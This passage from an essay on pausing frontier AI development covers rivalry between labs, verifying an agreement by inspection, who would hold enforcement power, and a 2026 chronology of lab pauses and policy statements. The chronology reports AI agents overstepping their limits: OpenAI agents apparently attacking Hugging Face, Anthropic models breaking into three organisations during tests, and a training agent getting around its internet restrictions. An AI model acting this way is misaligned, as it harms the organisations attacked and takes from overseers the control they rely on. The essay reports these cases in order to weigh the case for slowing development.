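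The loss may also be smaller than it seems, because people would keep the AI they already have during a pause. According to Reed's summary of a 2026 podcast interview about slowing AI, the guest thinks a pause need not stop economic growth while companies are still far from fully using current models. The novelist and technology blogger Robin Sloan makes the same point and credits it to Anthropic's Jack Clark, who says businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing what already exists. This is a good argument if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it is weaker for medicines that only a more capable system could discover.

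Rivals are a more serious problem. Suppose the most careful developer is six months ahead of the next. It can pause for three months and keep its lead, but if it pauses for nine, a less careful company will be in front, and the pause may have made everyone less safe. A pause longer than the leader's advantage therefore has to include its rivals. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe an interview in which Kokotajlo discussed how the United States and China might agree to this. He presents the plan as a proposal, not a forecast, and expects very fast growth even with the slowdown.

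Such an agreement would depend on inspection. Ord thinks people dismiss inspection too quickly, and he points to the Cold War, when the two sides found ways to prove that they were destroying weapons. After the START treaty of 1991, the United States cut up hundreds of retired B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the desert, where Russian satellites could count them. Computer chips are easier to hide than bombers, though the largest data centres are not. Inspectors would also have to consider the risk, raised by McAleese, that computing power could pile up during a delay and developers might then leap ahead when it ended.

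A limit on technology also gives power to whoever enforces it. The guest in Reed's summary thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow the most advanced AI substantially. Having so few people involved makes an agreement look easier, but the same people could also decide whom to exempt. In his 2025 interview, Ord discussed treating AI like nuclear power. Only vetted staff would use it directly, and everyone else would buy the drugs and other products they made with it. This would keep AI away from terrorists but leave a small group in charge of it. Ord also considered giving everyone equal access to the same advanced AI, which would spread power but put dangerous abilities in more hands.

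Buterin tries to limit the enforcers' power through the design of the chips. In his plan, large AI machines would need weekly approval from three international bodies, which would have to approve every machine or none. If this worked, the enforcers could not shut down a rival's machines and keep their own running. But all the major powers would have to accept chips that foreigners could help to turn off.

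### What happened in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new safety policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is the reasoning of the two-country game. By the summer, according to Sloan, the Anthropic Institute was saying that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

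In July prominent people in AI signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". NonZero Newsletter (2026) published a conversation about it between the journalist Robert Wright and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt. They discussed whether the letter had asked for too little and how sharply the mood had changed.

On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and stopped outside cyber evaluations. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub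 Pachocki, who wrote in early September that no lab had solved safety well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared standards.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Eight days later an agent that OpenAI was training got around its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a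 new model that had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

President Trump, by contrast, said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) records a similar promise he made three days later. That same day, he and six companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

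Most of this looks like reaction, since nearly every pause followed an incident, which is how Haldane expected people to learn. The companies responded within weeks, whereas leaded petrol took decades to control, but the pauses were small. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, a two-week stop to all progress leaves that length only about 8 percent shorter than it would have been. OpenAI used the time to increase its safety work, but the agent escaped its restrictions only 23 days after the company restarted its largest run.

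The shelved release is better evidence of foresight, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model. The statements by Pachocki, Amodei and Altman also suggest that some leaders now see the race as a coordination failure and would accept a joint limit. These leaders may have other motives, since a slowdown could protect the companies already in front. But even if they mean it, better judgment among individuals has not yet become collective judgment, because no rule requires rival companies to slow down together and each company decides when its own pause ends.

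METR's visit to Anthropic in the autumn came close to the outside scrutiny that Amodei had asked for, but METR found that the company was speeding up. In November, reviewers were already testing GPT-6.2 Astra, the version after the one OpenAI had shelved.
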